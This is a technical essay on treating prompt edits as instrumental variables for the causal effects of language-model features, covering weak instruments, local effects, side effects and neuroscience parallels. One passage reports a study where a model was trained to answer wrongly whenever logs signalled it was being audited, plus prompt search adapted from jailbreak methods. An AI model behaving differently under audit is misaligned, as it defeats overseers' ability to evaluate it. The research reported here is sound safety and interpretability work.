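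Lee and colleagues show that their adjusted intervals have a shorter expected length than Anderson-Rubin intervals when both are finite. Their method also needs only the published estimate, standard error and F, which is useful for reassessing old studies. A researcher who has run the prompts has all the data, so the Anderson-Rubin interval seems the better default.

### What more questions can fix

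Staiger and Stock built their theory around samples in which F stays small even though there are many observations. Economists often face this situation and cannot simply collect more data. In a prompt experiment, the average shift is a fixed property of the model, the sentence and the kind of question, so F grows in proportion to the number of questions. With paired runs,

F = n × (average change in M / standard deviation of the change in M)²

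where n is the number of questions.

Suppose that the relevant sentence raises confidence by 0.4 on average, that the change varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1, and that the true effect is 0.5. Suppose also that, across questions, each extra unit of change in confidence comes with an extra 1.0 of change in the log-odds, twice the true effect, because other features change along with confidence. The table gives typical 95% Anderson-Rubin intervals for this made-up case. The last column adds a side effect of 0.4, as in the earlier example where the Wald ratio was 1.5.

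| Questions | F | Interval, no average side effect | Interval, side effect of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | −24 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 26 |
| 100 | 16 | −0.15 to 0.83 | 1.17 to 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 160 | 0.36 to 0.62 | 1.38 to 1.64 |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 1.46 to 1.54 |

A few thousand questions are enough to make the weak instrument problem negligible, even though the sentence moves confidence by less than half a standard deviation, provided that the sentence affects the outcome only through confidence (the exclusion restriction). If it also acts through other features, the intervals narrow around the wrong value as questions are added. The first-stage F statistic doesn't reveal this problem because it compares the shift in confidence with sampling noise. Researchers should therefore also report the raw shift and compare it with how much the sentence moves other features.

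The additional questions have to be new, because running the same question again gives the same activations and output probabilities. New questions may also resemble one another, so a thousand generated from 20 templates could contain little more information than 20 independent ones. The standard errors should allow for this by grouping questions by template. Andrews, Stock and Sun warn that an F-statistic calculated on a false assumption of independent, equally noisy observations can be very large even when the instruments are weak.

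If the claim concerns only the 1,000 questions in a particular benchmark, and the researcher runs all of them, the Wald ratio for that benchmark has no sampling noise. It may still be a poor estimate of the feature's effect if exclusion fails.

### Dozens of paraphrases

A researcher might write 50 versions of a sentence in case any one wording has quirks, but entering each version as a separate instrument would be a mistake.

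The classic warning about weak instruments comes from a study of how education affects earnings. It used people's quarter of birth, combined with other characteristics, as instruments for schooling, and concluded that the plain regression estimate was unbiased or slightly too low. When Staiger and Stock reanalysed the data, a plain regression gave a 6% return to education, and two-stage least squares with many instruments gave almost the same answer. With fewer instruments and a more reliable estimator, they got 8% to 10%, with a typical 95% interval from 5% to 15%. Even with more than 329,000 people in the sample, the first-stage F was below 5 in several versions of the analysis.

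The apparent agreement was partly an artefact of the method. Each additional instrument lets the first regression fit more of the chance variation in the cause, which contains the confounding that the instruments were supposed to remove. The estimate keeps roughly 1/F of the plain regression's bias, where F is the first regression's F-statistic.

Suppose each question gets one sentence at random, either the irrelevant one or one of the 50 relevant versions, and all 50 raise confidence equally. Suppose also that F is about 101 with a single yes-or-no instrument for relevance. Replacing that instrument with 50, one for each version, adds no information but spreads the same signal over 50 coefficients, so F falls to about 3 and about a third of the confounding bias returns. If the true effect is 0.5 and a plain regression gives 1.0, the estimate will be about 0.67.

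The simple remedy is to treat all 50 versions as one instrument. This averages out side effects specific to one wording, but not those that all the versions share. Running every question under every version also reduces the bias, because fixed differences between questions cancel out. But a wording can still suit particular questions by chance, so the bias disappears only when there are many more questions than versions.

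Estimating the effect separately for each version of the prompt is still a useful check. If the estimates differ by more than sampling noise, either some versions violate exclusion or the effect varies between contexts. Agreement is weaker evidence that exclusion holds, since paraphrases probably share most of their side effects.

### Searching for stronger prompts

A better prompt can increase the average shift, but more questions cannot. Several methods search automatically for text that strongly activates a chosen feature. They were built mainly to find out what features respond to or what triggers bad behaviour, not to produce instruments.

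*Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) introduced evolutionary prompt optimisation, which adapts a method for finding text that gets models to produce objectionable content. It searches for text that maximises a feature's activation minus a penalty for unnatural text. The penalty is based on cross-entropy, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text and is lower for more fluent text.

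The search starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, each with a different weight on fluency. At every step, it uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would most improve each prompt, tries 32 single-token replacements per prompt, and keeps the best candidate for each of the eight weights. After 300 steps, the prompts range from fluent ones that activate the feature weakly to garbled ones that activate it strongly.

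Thompson and colleagues tested this on Pythia-12B, an open model, and found a steep trade-off. For one neuron in layer 2, a prompt with a cross-entropy of 4.4 produced an activation of 2.59, while raising the activation to 6.71 required a prompt with a cross-entropy of 12. Ordinary 12-token passages had a mean cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

They also optimised prompts for random directions in the residual stream, which is closer to the confidence example. Without a limit on cross-entropy, the optimised prompts moved activations further along these directions than anything in 100 million tokens of existing text. With cross-entropy below 6, roughly the range of ordinary text, existing passages did slightly better. A researcher who wants natural prompts may therefore do just as well by searching a large collection of real text.

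Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, improved the method with two variants. EPO-Assist periodically shows the current candidates to GPT-4o and asks it for new ones. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and has a second language model rewrite most of the rest. The researchers tested both variants on 205 sparse autoencoder features. For each method, they considered only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 and compared the ones that activated the feature most.

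EPO-Assist beat the original method on 57% of features and EPO-Inpainting beat it on 60%. EPO-Inpainting also beat the strongest examples from existing text on 96.9% of features, while GPT-4o alone, given a description of the feature and examples of text that activates it, did so on only 17.3%. These results look better for optimisation than Thompson and colleagues' did, but the fluency limit was looser, allowing a cross-entropy of 9. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, which come from a different model, that is nearly five standard deviations above the average for short passages.

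In another task, Graham and colleagues trained a model to give wrong answers whenever a system log contained signs that the model was being audited. Searching for text that produced wrong answers never recovered that kind of trigger. When they instead searched for text that moved activations along a probe direction for the trigger, the model gave wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. This large effect does not show that the direction caused the behaviour, because the optimised text also came to resemble the real trigger, which could have acted through other activations.

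*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) describes a newer method that builds prompts token by token from the model's own predictions, then refines several groups of them separately. It reached higher activations than evolutionary prompt optimisation on 78.6% of 486 Gemma 2 2B features, in a comparison that ignored fluency. In a separate test, Cardoso and colleagues found that stronger fluency penalties made it harder for a simpler gradient search to reach high activations.

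These methods would be more suitable for finding instruments if the search maximised the average change in the feature when the same text is added to many different questions, since an instrument has to work across contexts. The search should also penalise changes in other features, such as familiarity, although a penalty covers only the features that the researcher thought to measure. Cardoso and colleagues point out that such objectives can include further penalties, and they have optimised for two features at once.

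### Two costs of optimised prompts

Optimised text may be too unnatural to serve as an instrument. A garbled prompt can move the model as far from its natural distribution as steering does, and avoiding that shift is the main reason for using prompts.

Strong optimisation also finds odd shortcuts. In one of Graham and colleagues' tasks, the search had to edit a story about a healthcare plan so that "rash" became a more likely description of the plan. It inserted a reference to shingles, which made the medical meaning of "rash" more likely. A search for instruments should never target the output directly, as this search did, because it would favour text that changes the output by any route. But a search that targets a feature could find similar shortcuts, raising the activation without changing the property the feature supposedly represents.

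The other drawback is statistical. Evolutionary prompt optimisation with the settings above tries 8 × 32 × 300 = 76,800 candidates in one run. If the researcher scores them on a small sample of questions, some of the winning prompt's measured strength will be due to luck.

Suppose 100 sentences all have a true first stage of 0.4, and the researcher tries each on a different set of 25 questions, with a standard error of 0.2. The best of the 100 will typically appear to raise confidence by about 0.9. The extra 0.5 is due to chance and comes from questions where other features also moved. At the confounded rate of 1.0 per unit, it adds 0.5 to the expected change in output of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, for a total of 0.7. The ratio is then 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78, although the true effect is 0.5.

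Economists introduce the same error when they discard analyses with a low F. When Andrews, Stock and Sun simulated this by dropping every sample with F below 10, the highest rate of false rejections rose from under 35% to over 70%.

The solution is to select the sentence on one set of questions and estimate both the first stage and the reduced form on another. The winning sentence's first stage then falls to 0.4 on average, its reduced form falls to 0.2, and the ratio returns to 0.5. A researcher studying a language model can usually write or generate more questions for this, whereas economists often have only one dataset.

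### Which contexts the estimate describes

In 1994 Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist worked out what an instrument estimates when the effect differs from person to person. They considered a cause that is either present or absent, such as a vaccination. Some people would get vaccinated whether or not their physician received a letter, and others would not get vaccinated in either case. The letter cannot be used to estimate the effect on either group. If the letter never discourages anyone from getting vaccinated, the Wald ratio is the local average effect, which is the average effect among people who got vaccinated because of the letter.

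A feature such as confidence varies continuously, and a prompt can move it a lot in one context and a little in another. If context i has effect βᵢ and the prompt shifts its feature by pᵢ, then

Wald ratio = Σ pᵢβᵢ / Σ pᵢ

provided that side effects average zero. Contexts count in proportion to how far the prompt shifts them.

Suppose half the questions are obscure and half are well known. One unit of confidence adds 1.0 to the log-odds of answering an obscure question but only 0.2 for a well-known one. The sentence used as the instrument raises confidence by 3 on obscure questions and by 1 on well-known ones. The log-odds then rise by 3 and 0.2, an average of 1.6, while confidence rises by an average of 2. The estimate is the ratio of these averages, 0.8, whereas the plain mean of the two effects is 0.6. Both numbers are correct, but a different sentence that mainly affected well-known questions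 would give an estimate closer to 0.2.

The effect may also depend on where the feature starts. In 2000 Angrist, Kathryn Graddy and Imbens extended the theory to continuous causes and nonlinear effects, and applied it to the demand for fish. They showed that the ratio is a weighted average of the response's slope over the range that the instrument covers, with each value of the cause weighted in proportion to the share of units that the instrument moves past it.

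For example, suppose the response to confidence is the same for every question, with a slope of 1.0 when confidence is below zero and 0.2 when it is above. A sentence that moves confidence from −1 to 1 gives a ratio of 0.6, and one that moves it from 0 to 2 gives 0.2. So two valid instruments can give different estimates even when the questions are all alike. Researchers should report the range of values their prompt covered along with the estimate.

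### Prompts that push both ways

The local average effect is a sensible average only under monotonicity, meaning that the instrument never raises the cause in some cases and lowers it in others. Suppose the sentence instead lowers confidence by 1 on well-known questions. The output now changes by 3 on obscure questions and by −0.2 on well-known ones, an average of 1.4. Confidence changes by 3 and −1, an average of 1. The ratio of these averages is 1.4, which is larger than the effect in either group.

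The ratio can even have the wrong sign. If the sentence lowered confidence by 1 on obscure questions and raised it by 3 on well-known ones, the ratio would be −0.2, although higher confidence increases answering in both groups. When the positive and negative shifts nearly cancel, the first stage is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value.

Paired runs show on which questions confidence moved the wrong way, and how far. A few small reversals do little harm, since each question's weight is proportional to its shift. Reversals are also harmless if the effect is the same for every question. In the example used for the table above, confidence would fall on about a third of the questions if the changes followed a bell curve, but the ratio is still right because every question has an effect of 0.5.

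Deleting the questions on which confidence fell would introduce a new bias, because other features also tended to raise the output on the questions where confidence rose. In the same example, this deletion would move the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.79.

A better approach is to divide the questions into groups by something fixed in advance, such as how obscure the subject is, and estimate the effect in each group. In the two-group example, this gives effects of 1.0 and 0.2 even when the second shift is −1. The researcher can then weight the groups as the claim requires. Equal weights, for example, give a mean of 0.6. This approach works only if side effects average zero within each group and any variation in the effect within a group is unrelated to the size of the shift.

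### Whether local effects are worth having

In 2010 economists argued in print about whether local average effects answer useful questions. Angus Deaton objected that the instrument determines which effect the researcher estimates, and that researchers choose instruments for their availability. One of his examples was the effect of railway stations on poverty. Cities that got a station because of a government designation may have benefited more or less than cities where a planner is now considering one would.

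James Heckman and Sergio Urzúa argued that the problem gets worse when people have more than two options. An instrument that draws people into a training programme may draw some from work and others from college. The estimate then mixes the two comparisons, and the instrument alone cannot separate them. They favoured stating the question first and using an explicit model of people's choices to answer it, even though such models need more assumptions.

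Imbens replied in *Better LATE Than Nothing* (LATE is the local average treatment effect). He agreed that the effect for the whole population would often be more interesting. But if the data can establish the effect only for a subgroup, he thought researchers should report that and keep any extrapolation separate, so that readers can see which part depends on further assumptions.

Deaton's objection is weaker for prompts, because a researcher can design the sentence and choose the questions to suit the claim. Paired runs also show exactly which questions the prompt affected. Heckman and Urzúa's point is harder to answer. The same rise in confidence could replace ignorance on one question and a firmly held wrong answer on another, and a single number for "the effect of confidence" would combine the two effects.

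How much this matters depends on the claim. A local effect that is clearly different from zero is enough to show that confidence affects abstention, as long as exclusion holds. An estimate of zero is much weaker evidence that confidence has no effect, because the effect might occur only in contexts where the sentence did not shift confidence, or be positive in some contexts and negative in others. A local effect is also weak support for predictions about unusual inputs. For example, an estimate from everyday trivia questions gives little reason to expect the same effect when a user tries to make the model overconfident.

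## Experiments on what a prompt edit changes

Experiments on text rarely test the exclusion restriction for an internal feature, but several measure what a prompt edit changes besides its target. These side effects are common, and a popular way of measuring them misses the kind that would bias an instrumental variable estimate.

### Changing a patient's gender

The experiments in *Compared to What?* begin with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should make no difference to the diagnosis. When the researchers swapped every gendered word, an 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, altering about the same share of the tokens, it changed its answer on 14.1%. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the changes after the gender swap may not reflect gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter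 model changed its answer less often, on 7.4% of the questions after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, but this small difference was statistically significant.

The paraphrase has to match the edit in size because larger rewordings change more answers. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that altered 60% changed 14%.

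The researchers also repeated part of MedPerturb, a 2025 study that had found models' treatment decisions sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patients, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the writing more hesitant, or made it more colourful. Each edit was compared with a matched paraphrase on five measures of change, for each question and model, which gave 120 comparisons. Only five were significant after correcting for multiple tests, all for colourful writing and the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a detectable effect, although a study of 100 patients could miss a small one.

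The method can detect real effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers. In another test, two Qwen3 models read 4,472 short biographies and classified each person as a professor or a nurse. Rewriting a man's biography as a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, an effect far too consistent to be due to chance.

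### Every edit is a compound treatment

*Compared to What?* explains these results with an idea from epidemiology. A researcher can change "gender" in a prompt only by changing words, and there are many ways to change them. One version might change "male" to "female" in the first line, and another might change every pronoun. Each version also alters the syntax and the frequency of particular words, and the model may respond to any of these changes. Epidemiologists call such a bundle of changes a compound treatment. If different versions have different effects, "the effect of gender" has no single value.

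The standard responses to this problem are to specify the edit so narrowly that only one version remains, to show that many versions have the same effect, or to settle for the average effect across versions. The paraphrase comparison takes the third approach, because it tests whether the edits have a larger average effect than rewording alone.

A prompt edit used as an instrument can change more than the intended feature, because the other changes do no harm if they have no average effect on the output. If they do have an average effect, it is the side effect g.

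### Changed answers and average changes

A flip rate, the share of answers that change, counts changes in both directions, whereas a Wald ratio uses the average change, in which opposite changes cancel. Suppose a rewording raises the log-odds of answering by 1 on half of the questions and lowers them by 1 on the other half. The rewording could flip many borderline answers, but its average effect would be zero, so it would make the estimate noisier without biasing it. The 14.1% flip rate for paraphrases might come entirely from changes that cancel in this way.

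A small shift in one direction can change few answers but still bias the Wald ratio. In the biographies, the log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the model's choice. For the larger Qwen3 model, the gender swap changed answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. But if a sentence that raises confidence by 0.4 units also caused an unintended shift of 0.5, that shift would add 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 to the Wald ratio, more than twice the true effect of 0.5 in the running example.

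So the researcher needs the average signed change that paraphrasing causes, because the flip rate is not evidence for or against exclusion. One replication in *Compared to What?* measured the average probability of denying pain medication across 50 patient cases, using GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019. Paraphrasing shifted this average significantly in all 28 comparisons, and in 18 of them after correction for multiple tests. Adding "This patient record has been reviewed" shifted it for all eight demographic groups.

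The 28 comparisons reuse the same 50 cases, so they are far from independent, and newer models may be less sensitive to rewording. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that the effects of rewording average out. A researcher can check this with little work by writing several rewordings of the control sentence, running each with every question, and averaging the changes in the log-odds.

The biography experiment also cancelled out side effects that are the same in both directions, because the researchers used equal numbers of men's and women's biographies and swapped each one to the opposite gender. A researcher studying confidence could similarly use one sentence that raises it by 2 and another that lowers it by 2. If both sentences also add 0.4 to the log-odds, the output changes by 1.4 and −0.6. Dividing the difference of 2.0 by the difference of 4 in confidence gives the true effect of 0.5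 per unit. This fails for a side effect that reverses along with confidence, as familiarity might.

If the relevant sentence affects abstention more than the baseline paraphrase does, its meaning probably matters. But that meaning could act through familiarity just as well as through confidence, so the larger effect does not establish exclusion either.

### Natural and isolated effects

In *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023) studied the combined effect of an attribute and whatever usually comes with it, which they call the natural effect. They preferred it to the isolated effect, where the rest of the text does not vary with the attribute. Optimistic texts, for example, usually express positive emotion too, and it is hard to say what optimism without positive emotion would mean. They studied isolated effects in later work.

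That choice is sensible for many purposes. Someone studying what happens when writers sound more optimistic has little use for a kind of optimism that never occurs in real writing. But the claim that a particular feature causes abstention is closer to a claim about that feature's isolated effect, and an ordinary prompt edit also changes whatever usually accompanies the feature.

In their later work, Lin and colleagues tested whether adjusting for the rest of the text recovers isolated effects. The first test used Amazon reviews and simulated counts of "helpful" votes that depended on ten known categories of words. They estimated the effect of one category while adjusting for two of the others, then three, and so on up to all nine. The estimates moved steadily towards the true effect.

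The second, more realistic test used Reddit posts by people who had taken one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide, and compared the estimates with a clinical trial. Nearly every way of representing the rest of the post gave an effect in the right direction, but every 95% interval included both the trial's result and zero. One detailed representation, an embedding from the language model MPNet, predicted the drug so well that few comparable posts remained. Compressing it to 200 dimensions brought the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval.

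Adjustment therefore worked well when the researchers knew which other attributes mattered, but gave imprecise results when they did not. Research on activations is like the Reddit case because nobody has a complete list of the features that affect abstention.

### Texts from a steered writer

Another approach is to generate texts that differ mainly in one feature. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) did this with sparse autoencoders in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. One of their datasets contains public comments from Californian council meetings, labelled civil or uncivil. They found autoencoder features that distinguish the two groups, then steered a language model along one of these features while it wrote a response to a comment.

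They repeated this at 25 steering strengths for 300 texts from each of three datasets, with several features and three models, which produced 607,500 texts. They measured how strongly each feature was present in the result. Some features rose steadily with the steering strength, some stayed flat and then jumped, and others did not respond. Features in the middle layers generally scored best on a measure that combined a steady response with readable text.

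Steering also changes other features of the text, and Feldman and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume otherwise. Adjusting for a full embedding of the text does not solve this problem, because the embedding predicts almost perfectly whether the target feature is strong or weak. They therefore removed from the embedding whatever the target feature could predict and adjusted for the remainder. They prove that the bias is then at most 2Lδ, where δ is how much the other features still differ between the two groups of texts after the adjustment, and L is how sensitive the outcome is to those features.

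In simulations with a true average effect of 5, adjusting for the stripped embedding gave much less bias than adjusting for the full embedding. However, Feldman and colleagues generated the simulated outcomes from the stripped embeddings themselves. The simulations therefore leave out side effects that rise and fall with the target feature, which are the most troublesome kind for an instrument. Stripping the embedding means such a side effect is no longer adjusted for, even though it is still in the text. It would then count towards δ, and the bound could be too wide to help.

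These texts could still make good candidate prompts. The steering happens in the model that writes the text, so a second, unmodified model would read it like any other text. The steering strength could then serve as the instrument for a feature inside the second model. But exclusion would be doubtful, because any other changes the steering made to the text would also reach the second model.

### Edits that an independent judge has checked

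*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that automates experiments with prompt edits. CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and an AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause, running the model another 30 times after each edit. A separate judge assesses whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

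In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit changes a particular behaviour, and filtered them for quality. For Gemma, 1,637 claims had a concrete proposed mechanism. A second agent tried to reproduce each result from a description of the edit, and succeeded for 1,433. A further check removed edits that changed more than one thing, leaving 1,294. About one edit in eight therefore did not reproduce, and about one in ten of the rest had changed more than one thing, even though a capable investigator was trying to isolate causes.

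This check applies to the wording of the edit, but changing a single word can still shift many features inside the model, so passing the check is little evidence of exclusion. CHIVE's successful edits are also poor candidates for instruments because they were selected by their effect on the output, which favours edits with large side effects. A claim counted as true only if the edit had changed the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points.

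The main experiment tested whether tools that read activations help predict what an edit will do. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation with Gemma and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also consult one of three tools. One answered questions about Gemma's activations, one described them in plain language, and one listed the active features of a sparse autoencoder. The score is the chance that Opus rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

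| What the predictor could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| Conversation and question-answering tool | 0.810 |
| Conversation and plain-language descriptions | 0.808 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder features | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from them either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the plain-language descriptions. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Among 479 claims about edits that did change the behaviour, the descriptions Opus consulted included the causal link for only three.

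Some of the readings were misleading. Gemma once chose the streaming channel "xqc" when the user had not named one, copying the name from a seemingly unrelated default setting. The descriptions suggested that it was thinking of famous streamers, so Opus predicted that changing the setting would make no difference. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive.

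This result supports running experiments rather than relying on activation readings alone. It does not count against prompt instruments, because the predictor could read activations only from the original conversation, not the edited one.

### Several differently worded prompts

Economists have developed several ways to detect or allow for side effects. When there are more instruments than causes, they usually start with an overidentification test. According to *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (2022), the test's two hypotheses are that all the instruments are valid and that at least one is related to the part of the outcome that the estimated effect leaves unexplained. With one feature and two sentences, the test amounts to checking whether the two Wald ratios differ by more than sampling noise.

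Suppose four made-up sentences raise confidence by different amounts, and the true effect of confidence on the log-odds is 0.5 in both of the following cases. In the first, every sentence also adds 0.4 to the log-odds through a route other than confidence. In the second, this side effect is 0.2 per unit of confidence, as it might be if familiarity always rose in proportion to confidence.

| Rise in confidence | Change in output, constant side effect | Wald ratio | Change in output, proportional side effect | Wald ratio |
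|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| 2.0 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.70 |

A constant side effect makes the ratios differ. If the errors in the ratios of 0.90 and 0.70 are independent and each ratio has a standard error of 0.05, the ratios differ by 2.8 standard errors and the test rejects. A proportional side effect makes all four ratios 0.70, so the test does not reject, even though every estimate is 40% too high.

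The test can detect only differences in bias between the instruments, which is presumably why economists distrust a pass. Parente and Santos Silva (2012), in *A cautionary note on tests of overidentifying restrictions*, argue that such tests give little information about whether the instruments are valid. A rejection is also ambiguous, because the effect may vary between contexts.

The test is more useful if the sentences work in different ways. One sentence could state a relevant fact, another could rule out a wrong option, and a third could mention that most people find the question easy. These sentences are less likely to share a side effect than three paraphrases of the same fact. But the first two also help the model work out the answer, which could make it less likely to abstain even if the confidence feature doesn't change.

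### Questions on which the feature cannot move

Van Kippersluis and Rietveld's method estimates g from cases in which the instrument does not shift the cause. They applied it to research on US Catholic high schools that had used being Catholic as an instrument for attending one. The standard estimate was that attendance raised the chance of graduating by 25 percentage points. But being Catholic was also associated with better results among children at state schools, practically none of whom went on to a Catholic high school. Subtracting this direct effect reduced the estimate to about 1 point, with a standard error of 4.5.

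The quarter-of-birth instrument for schooling has a similar problem. It depends on laws that kept some children in school longer, but earnings also varied with quarter of birth among men born in the nineteenth century, to whom those laws did not apply.

This correction assumes that the direct effect is the same in the selected group as in everyone else. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld find this most plausible when the instrument cannot affect the group by construction, as with a genetic instrument for prostate cancer, which cannot cause the disease in women. Even so, they advise against relying heavily on the corrected estimate and recommend allowing for uncertainty in g.

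With prompts, the researcher could choose questions to which the added sentence is irrelevant. For example, a fact about the Colosseum should not change the model's confidence about chemistry. If abstention on chemistry questions still differs between the fact and the control sentence, the difference must come from something else about the two sentences, such as their tone. Choosing questions this way is better than selecting those on which confidence happened not to change, because the researcher can do it before running the model.

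However, the fact about the Colosseum does not make chemistry more familiar either. The chemistry questions can therefore reveal side effects of tone, but not those that depend on the sentence being relevant. Suppose tone accounts for 0.1 of the total side effect of 0.4, and familiarity for the rest. The correction then lowers the estimate from 0.7 to (1.4 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.65, still well above 0.5.

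### Limits on the side effect

The earlier calculation, which let g lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, is the simplest version of an approach that *Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) applied to questions such as how demand for margarine responds to its price. Another version gives g a probability distribution, and the uncertainty in g adds to the sampling error.

Suppose the researcher thinks g is about 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the Wald ratio has a standard error of 0.05. If a sentence raises confidence by 2, the corrected estimate is 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.64. If a sentence raises confidence by only 0.4, the interval again runs from 0 to 1.

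Sometimes the researcher knows only the direction of the side effect. If the sentence raises confidence and any side effect also encourages answering, the Wald ratio is an upper limit on the true effect. The researcher can also report how large g would have to be to explain the entire result. For the stronger sentence, g would have to be 1.4, the whole change in the output. For a rough comparison, the gender swap in the biographies shifted the log-odds by about 0.5, although that result comes from different models and a different task.

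The weakness of this approach is that the data cannot show whether the chosen limit is right. The average effects of paraphrases could help set it, but they cover only side effects of wording, so a limit based on them would be too small if familiarity also matters.

### Egger regression

Geneticists often have dozens of instruments, because many genetic variants may affect a trait such as cholesterol. Some of these variants probably also affect the outcome by other routes. In 2015 Jack Bowden, George Davey Smith and Stephen Burgess adapted Egger regression, a test for publication bias, to this problem. The researcher estimates each variant's effect on the trait and on the outcome, then fits a straight line through these pairs of estimates. The slope estimates the trait's effect on the outcome, and the intercept estimates the variants' average effect on the outcome by other routes.

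In the first case in the table of four sentences, for example, the outputs of 0.65, 0.90, 1.15 and 1.40 lie on a line with a slope of 0.5, which is the true effect, and an intercept of 0.4, which is the side effect. The slope gives the right answer even though all four sentences are invalid instruments. The side effects can vary from sentence to sentence, as long as they are unrelated to how much each sentence raises confidence. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld discuss a method that compares groups with different first stages and relies on a similar assumption.

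This assumption is hard to defend for prompts because a more informative sentence is likely to raise both confidence and familiarity, whereas genetic variants may act through different biological pathways. In the second case in the table, the line has a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of zero, so Egger regression gives the wrong effect and no sign of a problem. Egger regression also requires enough sentences of clearly different strengths to fit a line, and it assumes that confidence has the same effect whichever sentence raises it.

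The other methods do no better in the second case. All the Wald ratios agree, so the overidentification test passes. Familiarity does not change on questions where confidence does not change, so there appears to be no side effect to subtract. The bounds for the strongest sentence include the true effect only if the researcher allowed in advance for a side effect of at least 0.4. As before, the researcher would need a sentence that changes familiarity and confidence in a different proportion, or another kind of evidence, such as overwriting the confidence feature directly.

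## Instrumental variables in neuroscience and image classifiers

When a prompt raises familiarity along with confidence, an instrument that affects only one internal unit would help. Neuroscientists have come closer to this, using instrumental variables to estimate the effects of single neurons or brain regions, though mostly in simulations. Researchers who study image classifiers have also used the method, but with instruments that are harder to justify.

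### Light that reaches too many neurons

In optogenetics, neuroscientists give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, called an opsin, and then shine a laser on them to make them fire. The light usually stimulates many neurons at once, so if neuron A fires in response and neuron C fires just afterwards, A or any of the other stimulated neurons could have driven C.

*Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues, 2023) simulated the simplest case, in which light stimulates neurons A and B but only B connects to C. Because A and B tend to fire together, an ordinary regression wrongly indicated that A drives C. Cross-correlation, a common method that counts how often one neuron fires shortly after another, gave the same wrong result.

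Randomly timed laser pulses fail the exclusion restriction as an instrument for A, because they also affect C through B. A prompt has the same weakness, since it changes many activations besides the one under study.

The light is also hard to confine. Its intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance from the optical fibre, but the number of neurons at a given distance rises with the square, and each neuron's response falls more slowly than the intensity does. Lepperød and colleagues calculated that the neurons 500 micrometres from the fibre respond more in total than those 100 micrometres away.

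### Moments when a neuron cannot fire

A neuron is refractory for a few milliseconds after it fires, and at first no amount of stimulation can make it fire again. Lepperød and colleagues used this refractory period as their instrument. A pulse that arrives while neuron A is refractory can't make A fire, but it can still make neuron B fire. Comparing these pulses with all the others should show how much A's response contributes to B's firing.

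They recorded three yes-or-no variables for each pulse, in successive windows of 2 milliseconds. Z is 1 if A fired just before the pulse and is therefore refractory. X is 1 if A fires in response. Y is 1 if C fires in the window after that. The estimate is a Wald ratio:

(average Y when Z = 0 − average Y when Z = 1) / (average X when Z = 0 − average X when Z = 1)

The last term is zero, because A cannot fire when it is refractory. Suppose that when A is able to fire, it responds to half of the pulses, and C fires after 6% of all pulses. When A is refractory, C fires after 5% of pulses. The ratio is (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.02, so an extra spike from A raises the probability that C fires by 2 percentage points. This includes any effect that passes through other neurons.

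Experimenters don't randomise when A is refractory. A neuron is more likely to have just fired, and so to be refractory, when the whole network is active, and C is then more likely to fire too. Lepperød and colleagues argue that the exact timing of spikes is still close to random. To reduce the remaining bias, they subtracted the spikes in the preceding window from those in each response window, a technique called difference-in-differences. In the three-neuron network, the instrument alone gave a slightly negative estimate of A's effect on C, and adding the subtraction brought the estimate close to the true value of zero.

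The exclusion restriction may also be violated. A is refractory because it has just fired, and that earlier spike can affect C. In the simulations, a spike influenced connected neurons for 5 milliseconds, long enough to reach the window in which Y is measured. Subtracting the preceding window may not remove this effect exactly.

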